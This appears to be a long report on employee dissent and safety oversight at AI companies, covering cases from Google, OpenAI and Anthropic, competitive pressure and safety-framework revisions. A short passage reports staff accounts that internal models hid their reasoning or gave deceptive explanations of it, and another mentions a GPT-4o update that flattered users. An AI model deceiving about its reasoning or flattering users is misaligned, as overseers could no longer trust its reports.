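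Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer measured psychological safety, a shared belief among team members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing, without suffering for it. Members of teams with more psychological safety asked for help and discussed errors more often, and managers and colleagues who received these teams' work rated their performance higher. But a team may feel safe partly because it is doing well.

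Lance Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was correlated with sharing information, learning and performing well. Most of the underlying studies were surveys, so it is still unclear whether psychological safety causes these outcomes.

Another meta-analysis, by Elad Sherf and colleagues (2021), found that speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites. Psychological safety was more closely related to how much people withheld, while the belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to how much they spoke up. Reassuring staff that they are safe may therefore not be enough to make them raise concerns. A meta-analysis by Melissa Chamberlin and colleagues (2017) separated suggestions for improvement from warnings about harmful practices. People who made suggestions tended to get better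 performance ratings, while people who gave warnings tended to get slightly worse ones. This supports Kate's tactic, and it suggests that evaluation leads may be at a disadvantage in performance ratings because their job consists largely of giving warnings.

An executive who hears no objections at a pre-launch meeting has to know how freely people object to judge how reassuring the silence is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, and each of five engineers would have a 50% chance of noticing it. If engineers who notice the fault mention it 90% of the time, silence from all five lowers the probability of a fault to about 0.6%. If they mention it only 20% of the time, the same silence lowers the probability to only about 6%. These figures assume that the engineers act independently and raise no false alarms.

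### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training data. In November, Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company did not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group, criticising Google's treatment of women and its diversity work. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

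Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the company had respected her decision to leave. He said she had submitted the paper one day before the deadline rather than the required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Her supporters replied that colleagues often submitted papers at equally short notice. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

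Gebru objected internally and threatened to leave, and Google acted on the threat. Such a threat gives a dissenter power only if the employer wants them to stay. She might have kept her job if she had not threatened to leave, but she would also have had less bargaining power.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the distress the episode had caused. In February 2021 Google announced changes to how it handled departures and put a new executive in charge of responsible AI. It did not publish the findings of its internal review or reverse its decision. That month it also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out in March anyway. The dispute was not directly about products, and there is little sign that it changed any,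 but it did affect other people who might have spoken up. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence that speaking up was risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Google had responded differently in 2018, when about 4,000 employees asked it to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen people resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. The request was specific and came from a large group, and the contract was small for a company of Google's size, so agreeing meant giving up relatively little revenue.

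### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling much more capable future systems, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most people who left OpenAI said much less. One likely reason, which the news site Vox then reported, was that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later described the Indian trial of GPT-4, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

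Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave the company similar powers. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the clause and told most former employees it would not hold them to their promise.

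This is the clearest case of dissent changing a company's practice, and it happened through the press. The documents settled the facts, the practice was hard to defend, and ending it did not delay any product. A leaked memo about a model with a 10% chance of being faulty is unlikely to bring change as quickly.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four still at the company signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism, to create an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

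OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. OpenAI and Anthropic now have policies that meet some of the letter's requests, and California's SB 53 also meets some of them. The letter probably helped bring about these changes, but it is hard to say how much because lawmakers and whistleblower groups were pressing for similar ones.

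### The letters and resignation of 2026

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 had far more signatories, with 1,134 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It asked only that the US government support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

The letter was voice but hardly dissent, since its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter asked the government, not employers, to act, so a company could agree with all of it without changing its launch dates.

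Even so, some people were cautious about signing. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 267 anonymous entries, nearly a quarter of the total. Some of these people may have worried about online abuse rather than how their managers would react. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. The other 90% or more may have disagreed, not cared or never seen the letter.

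The signatories also wanted different things. One OpenAI employee wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while another was "not in favor of stopping". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause. Mild wording made this coalition possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the wording also hid how dangerous many signatories think the technology is.

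In late September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with the AI industry. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The letter may have contributed to the order and agreement, but so may that summer's security incidents.

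Another letter in 2026 was closer to dissent than the July letter because it asked the signatories' employers to give something up. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

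#### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Two people who signed the July letter later went much further. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on early-stage model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake, and he objected to private companies making such decisions alone, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

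Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He still had the same job in late November, judging by The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). This is decent evidence that Anthropic tolerates blunt criticism from a senior researcher, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a junior employee who criticised a particular launch.

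In an unusual reply, Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Within days, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He gave his own reasons, including how much faster AI had advanced since the summer, and he may have been planning the essay before Coxon resigned. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has a section on voluntary actions Anthropic has taken.

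Coxon's and Hubinger's choices illustrate Hirschman's trade-off. Coxon got worldwide attention but can no longer object in a meeting at Anthropic. Hubinger still can, but his presence may also reassure people that the company has critics on its staff. It is not clear which of them had more effect on Anthropic's decisions.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts given in November by more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some of these people thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources said that the models were hard to control in internal tests, and that some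 hid their reasoning or gave deceptive explanations of it.

Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. But Mills does not describe a case in which an executive overruled a safety finding. The report also does not specify how many employees "many" means, and the sources may be more worried than their colleagues, since people who are not worried have less reason to contact a journalist.

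OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may slow down or hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson did not link that delay to staff objections. In the quoted replies, neither company disputed that its employees had these doubts.

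The sources described open debate inside both companies, including over whether to reserve future models for internal use, so these employees do not seem to have been afraid to raise the subject. They more likely went to the press because they thought internal debate was not enough to influence the people who decide. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal would leave part of the danger in place.

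### Whether more dissent is better

People remember dissenters who turned out to be right, such as the engineers at Thiokol, and mostly forget those who objected to launches that went well. The famous cases therefore make dissenters seem more reliable than they are. The evaluation lead in the hypothetical launch has a 90% chance of being wrong about the fault, and a company that gave in to every such objection would release very little.

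An objection can be useful even when it is wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose among job candidates after giving each member different information. Groups that began in disagreement chose the best candidate more often than groups that began by agreeing on a worse one. This was true even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate, because disagreement made people share and discuss more of what they knew. In the hypothetical case, the lead's mistaken worry about one fault might prompt engineers to look at data that reveals another.

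Studies of real teams are less encouraging. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart (2003) combined about 30 studies and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. A larger meta-analysis of 116 studies by Frank de Wit and colleagues (2012) found almost no overall relationship, though disagreement was less harmful when it did not turn into personal conflict. These results do not show that dissent harms performance, because some of the teams may have argued because they were already doing badly, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more dissent is always better.

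An organisation can also welcome objections and ignore them. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the US government, described in 1968 how the Johnson administration "domesticated" officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, a senior diplomat, to act as the official devil's advocate, which let him feel he had done his duty and them feel they had heard both sides. The president reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman used this account to argue that dissenters lose influence when their position is known in advance, especially if everyone knows they won't resign.

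An AI company could do the same to its safety staff without punishing anyone. Its meetings would include a critic and its surveys would show high psychological safety, but its launches would go ahead as planned. Counting objections is therefore a poor way to measure oversight. It is more useful to pick some past objections and find out what the company did about each.

### What a good answer requires

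A company can answer dissent well without agreeing with it. As with any escalated concern, the answer must come in time from someone who can change the decision. It must also address the concern itself. If the evaluation lead writes that there is a 10% chance of a particular fault, replying that the company takes safety seriously does not address that concern.

The executive could instead reply that only 500 people will have the model in its first three weeks, that engineers will check those users' conversations for the fault every day, and that the company will withdraw the model if the fault appears even once. The lead can check each claim and may know that one is wrong, for example because the fault does not show up in the logs. Naming a result that would reverse the decision also gives the lead a reason to keep looking for the fault.

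Danielle King and colleagues (2019) found that employees were more willing to speak up again after a rejection if their manager had explained it considerately. Coworkers who knew about the concern should also hear the outcome, since they will use it to judge whether raising their own concerns is worthwhile.

The company should judge the lead by the evidence available when they objected. The lead said the fault probably did not exist, so its absence would not show that they were wrong to object. If a manager treats the objection as a false alarm at the next promotion round, the team will learn to report only dangers they are almost sure of, and few dangers in a new model are that certain before launch.

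## Does competition weaken oversight?

The evaluation lead's objection may get a careful answer and still lose, because a competitor is about to launch a similar model. Many critics of the AI industry think this happens routinely. On their view, companies keep their safety teams and published frameworks, but competition takes away the influence of both. The argument has four steps:

1. Competition raises the cost a company attaches to delay.
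2. The people who make release decisions respond to that cost.
3. An oversight body that depends on those people for time, information or standing cannot hold out against them.
4. So oversight loses its effect while its structures remain.

In the hypothetical launch, a three-week delay cost $15 million and prevented $24 million of expected harm. If there were also a 30% chance that a rival would launch a similar model during those weeks and permanently take customers worth $40 million, the expected cost of waiting would rise by $12 million to $27 million. A company that would have waited would then launch. The evidence about the fault would be the same, but the fault would have to be more than 11.25% likely, instead of 6.25%, to justify the delay.

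Most of the extra $12 million is not a loss to society, because the rival gains the customers that the company loses. Competition can therefore make a delay too expensive for one company even when it is still worthwhile for society as a whole. The executive is responding to real costs and may still sincerely support the safety framework.

### Frimpong's study of four companies

Frimpong's study is the most direct attempt to examine this argument at AI companies. He attributes ethics suppression, his term for formal oversight with little practical effect, to a shift in authority, timing, priorities or the ability to escalate concerns. Unlike ethics washing, it does not depend on a company's motives, so it can occur even at a sincere company. He also thinks the process can reverse, for example when attention from regulators or the public increases.

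He proposes five mechanisms:

- reduced escalation capacity, where reviewers can advise but cannot challenge or change a decision
- temporal compression, where faster development leaves less time for review
- strategic prioritisation, where speed and market position push ethical concerns aside
- organisational fragmentation, where so many departments share responsibility that nobody is clearly accountable
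- institutional visibility without operational authority, where ethics is prominent in public but weak inside the company

The last of these nearly repeats the definition of ethics suppression, so finding it at a company does not explain much.

Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public material, including company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic papers. He coded this material by hand under five headings: ethics structures, operational authority, competitive pressure, escalation capacity and governance outcome. He reported a pattern only when several independent sources supported it.

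Frimpong found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all had visible ethics structures. Google had spread ethics work across many departments, which made it more prominent but diluted its authority. At OpenAI, pressure to deploy quickly left less room for caution and dissent. Meta often addressed problems after deployment instead of during development. Microsoft had well-established formal reviews and less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI. He concludes that competition can weaken oversight through incentives and structures, even when a company has mature governance and no one openly rejects ethics.

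He acknowledges that he coded the documents alone and had no interviews or internal records. Another researcher might have read the same documents differently, and public documents rarely reveal how a company reached a decision.

His choice of cases is a bigger problem. The study included only companies that had a documented controversy and were heavily exposed to competition. Without companies that faced little competition, or that faced heavy competition without a controversy, it cannot show that competition caused the controversies. Organisations without commercial rivals also ignore their safety staff, as NASA did before the Columbia accident.

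Frimpong takes Microsoft as a sign that even established oversight is exposed to pressure, but oversight can be exposed to pressure without giving way to it. The Microsoft case cannot test the theory if both conflict and the absence of conflict count as support for it.

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles and had about 30 employees in 2020. In a recording of an earlier meeting, an executive told the team that the pressure from top leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it was investing more in responsible AI work overall.

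### Where the argument could fail

Competition can also make a bad release more costly, because disappointed customers can switch to a competitor. If the fault in the hypothetical model would drive away customers worth $100 million, waiting saves the company another 0.1 × 0.8 × $100 million = $8 million. The total benefit of waiting is then $32 million, which is more than the $27 million it costs, so the company waits after all.

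Frimpong argues that the costs of failure can outweigh the short-term gains from weak oversight. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 critique, gives a small example. An OpenAI employee boasted that an update to GPT-4o was the quickest the company had shipped. Days later OpenAI withdrew recent updates, which had made the model agree with almost anything users told it.

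Boeing's experience is a reason not to rely on liability to keep companies careful. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The prospect of heavy losses did not prevent the two crashes, which cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion or more, probably far more than a delay would have. Boeing's managers could see Airbus taking orders, while a crash was only a possibility. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of being sued deters it little more once the possible harm exceeds that amount. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls liability vital but insufficient, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, making much the same point.

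Investors do not always punish delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence, because in the announcement Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, and some investors may have concluded that the new model was very powerful.

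The delay also shows that executives do not always give in to competition. Amodei said it was proactive and that no incident had prompted it. He added that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). OpenAI had paused some of its work earlier in the year, though mostly after incidents.

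These cases show that competition does not always override oversight. It would still weaken oversight if it made such decisions rarer or later, and there is some evidence that it does. In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google also planned a "green lane" to speed up reviews. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's launch led a company to change its approach to review, although it does not show that any particular review got worse.

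Competition can also improve safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. But Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's idea of top safety practice is still "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to copy it does too little to make up for speeding them up.

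The best evidence that inspectors become lenient when they depend on the people they inspect comes from outside AI. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some plants to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to rechecks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

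Both studies concern outside inspectors, so they apply only loosely to a safety team inside a company. But they suggest that competition is most harmful when a checker's income depends on being lenient, and that changing who pays the checker can help.

The final step of the argument also assumes that outsiders expect the company to have oversight structures. Without that expectation, a company whose reviewers have lost influence might disband them, as Microsoft did with one team. Outsiders increasingly do expect such structures, now that California and the EU require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

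### How standards slip

So far the executive has considered each launch separately and weighed the downsides of delaying it. Standards can also fall gradually, without anyone deciding to lower them.

Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the Challenger accident, called one form of this the normalisation of deviance. She traced the accident back to the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when hot gas damaged an O-ring even though the design was supposed to prevent this. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the safety margin was still sufficient, and managers formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, engineers and managers repeated the process, judging each case by what they had accepted before.

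In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, years of pressure had changed what managers considered normal, and they did not knowingly risk the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. If the same thing happens at AI companies, asking executives whether competition influenced a release will reveal little, because they will honestly say that it did not.

Successful launches make the problem worse. Suppose that shortening a review raises the chance of a disastrous launch from 1% to 3%. The chance that ten launches all go well is then about 90% under the full review and 74% under the short one. Ten good launches are therefore only slight evidence that the short review is as safe as the full one, but they may feel like proof to the people involved.

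In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar drift in terms of three boundaries. An organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, overworks its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid economic failure, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the organisation towards the third boundary, though nobody intends this.

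That boundary is also the hardest to see. In a system with several layers of protection, skipping one check usually has no visible effect, because the other layers still work. Rasmussen did not expect appeals for caution to work for long, because the same pressures would soon use up any margin those appeals created. He preferred to make the boundary visible, which is roughly what an error budget does for an internet service.

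Rasmussen blamed several disasters, including Chernobyl, on drift toward unsafe practices under pressure to cut costs in a competitive environment. But the Soviet power industry had no market rivals. Production targets and political deadlines can evidently cause drift too, so ending competition would not eliminate it.

Both theories come mainly from studies of accidents, where the gradual weakening of safeguards is easy to see in hindsight. Companies also drop checks that are useless, which looks much the same at the time. For example, according to Anthropic's policy page, the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed some safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between evaluations to six months. This resembles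 Vaughan's sequence of deviation, analysis and acceptance. However, Anthropic published the lapses itself, and it plausibly explained that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a well-run organisation can withstand such pressures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads too fast for people to stop it. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both. He also warned that extra safety devices make a system more complex.

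The researchers who studied aircraft carriers disagreed, because carrier crews seemed to combine a strict hierarchy with deference to whoever knew most.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, although he had expected this to be a favourable case for high-reliability theory because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into a signal to launch, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them.

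Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. But no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and an officer did stop the aircraft. Members of the carrier group replied that they had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident.

The high-reliability studies are less reassuring about competition than they might seem. Their main cases were the navy, air traffic control and a regulated utility's nuclear plant. These organisations worked under intense pressure, but none would have gone out of business if a rival had moved faster.

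Airlines are a closer comparison. The United States removed most controls on fares and routes after 1978, and flying continued to become safer. Nancy Rose (1990) found, however, that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Airlines can therefore compete hard and still be very safe, though financial strain seems to make them less so. But they compete under a regulator that can ground their aircraft, and American AI companies have no comparable regulator.

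### Anthropic's policy revision

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and gave competition as a reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

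Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft of model weights by the most capable states became a recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

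Three commitments in an appendix depend on competitors. The first two cover "highly capable" models, which the policy defines roughly as those that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary for as long as it has a significant lead |
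| All rivals with such models, or close to having them, clearly have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which may well be the normal state of a competitive race. In April Anthropic added a clarification, which also appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it remains free to pause in other situations and "would strongly consider" doing so.

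In the hypothetical launch, a conditional promise can work if the only obstacle to waiting is the risk that a rival will launch first. Two companies that trust each other will then both wait, since waiting costs each $15 million and avoids $24 million of harm. But if a company that launches alone also wins $40 million of business from the one that waits, waiting costs each company $55 million, including the forgone business, even when its rival waits. Both then prefer to launch, so they need an enforceable agreement or a regulator.

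#### The reasons for the change

Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that pausing alone would help less careful rivals. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In effect, Anthropic confirmed that the first two steps of the argument applied to its own policy. But Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it changed its promise in anticipation of pressure.

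Anthropic's other reasons were that capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected, governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without their help. The company could have kept its promise on paper by defining future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connects the change to a pressure campaign by the Pentagon. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about military use of its models, and the company rejected the arrangement it was offered, so the timing alone is not good evidence of a link.

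#### What critics said

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also pointed out that Anthropic can alter the new policy at any time, so the policy depends mainly on trust. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the greater transparency but worried about "frog-boiling", in which a series of small rationalisations adds up to a large change.

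Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wanted people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. He wrote that it should be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons", but not to change policies in general.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They note that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In a footnote to the second, from 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

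Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and they accept that the policy gave the company a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. But they think the change in policy makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals and to board approval of its most capable models. Neither commitment would burden the company much or depend on what competitors do.

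#### Erosion or honest revision

The revision does not fit ethics suppression well, because there the formal commitment survives while its effect fades, and Anthropic openly changed the commitment itself. If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic would not have paused anyway, the revision reduced the gap between its policy and its practice. The revision could still be erosion, because a company can be honest about lowering a standard under pressure.

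The best evidence for erosion is that Anthropic loosened a rule just as it seemed about to apply. The old policy required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks of misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise of that explanation. However, Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, and it gave the difficulty of judging the threshold as one reason for the rewrite.

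Later changes have gone in different directions. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. The new policy also relies on nonbinding public safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these in October, nearly three months early, by building an internal method for finding weaknesses in its filters that was at least as good as its public bug bounty programme. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, so this is only modest evidence that the new system works.

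The November delay is stronger evidence that the revision was honest, because Anthropic postponed training even though it no longer had a general promise to do so. But Nolan reports that a coalition had declared Anthropic unsafe shortly before, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its offices. OpenAI had also paused some of its own work by then, so waiting may have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage.

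Oversight would face a harder test if Anthropic considered a model too dangerous while a less careful rival was close behind. The company would have to publish its reasoning if it went ahead, and its board and Trust would have to approve the Risk Report if comparisons with competitors played a major role.

The competitor clauses also allow a test in the opposite direction, because if competition was the real reason for weaker promises, Anthropic should strengthen its safeguards when its rivals improve theirs or when it gains a clear lead. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious model behaviour, for example, gives Anthropic a reason to check whether its own monitoring is as strict. If Anthropic could match better safeguards but doesn't, its argument about competitors will look much more like an excuse.

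## How to tell whether oversight has effect

Published policies are evidence of what a company has promised. If Anthropic copied OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, outsiders could read the new paragraph in its policy but would not see whether anyone ever stopped a training run because of it. To learn what actually happens, an outsider has to ask staff or examine the company's decisions, and companies reveal much less about both than about their policies.

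### What companies promise

The most detailed comparison of companies' promises is the December 2025 study of 12 frameworks by Stelling and colleagues. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose policy has changed a lot since the version studied. The scores are low partly because many of the criteria come from hazardous industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

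The median score for risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges them and who checks the result, was 20%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt existing governance practices, whereas nobody may yet have good methods for measuring some AI risks.

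This is plausible, but 75% may be harder to reach than it looks. Some of the best promises come from companies with less capable models. These companies may find promises easier to make because they face less pressure to act on them. One is G42, from the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write G42's framework.

| What the framework should contain | Best scores | Weakest scores |
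|---|---|---|
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, 75% | xAI and Cohere, 10% |
| Escalation procedures | NVIDIA, 75% | Five companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% or less |
| Ways to speak up safely | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Most companies, 10% or less |

Most companies explain how they will decide on a release, but far fewer assign anyone to challenge management's decisions. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on having a function that does this, and most mention no executive risk officer. The escalation scores mostly concern responses to incidents, such as pausing training after a security breach, so they are weak evidence of whether a worried employee can reach an executive.

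The study scored only companies' frameworks, so a company can be better than its score. OpenAI got only 25% on speaking up because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no promise not to retaliate. Its separate policy on raising concerns does forbid retaliation.

A company's practices can also be worse than its score. xAI scored 75% on speaking up and on public disclosure of risks. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (the document in which a developer normally reports its tests). Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell underrated companies from overrated ones without independent audits.

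Documents are more useful for noticing when a company weakens a promise. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in governance, while the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but an outsider no longer knows which of them to ask about a decision.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the latest edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each choosing how to weight the indicators.

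Anthropic came first with a C+ overall and a B for governance and accountability. OpenAI got a C for both, Google DeepMind got a C overall and a C- for governance, and Meta got a D+ for both. The other five companies got a D- or lower for governance.

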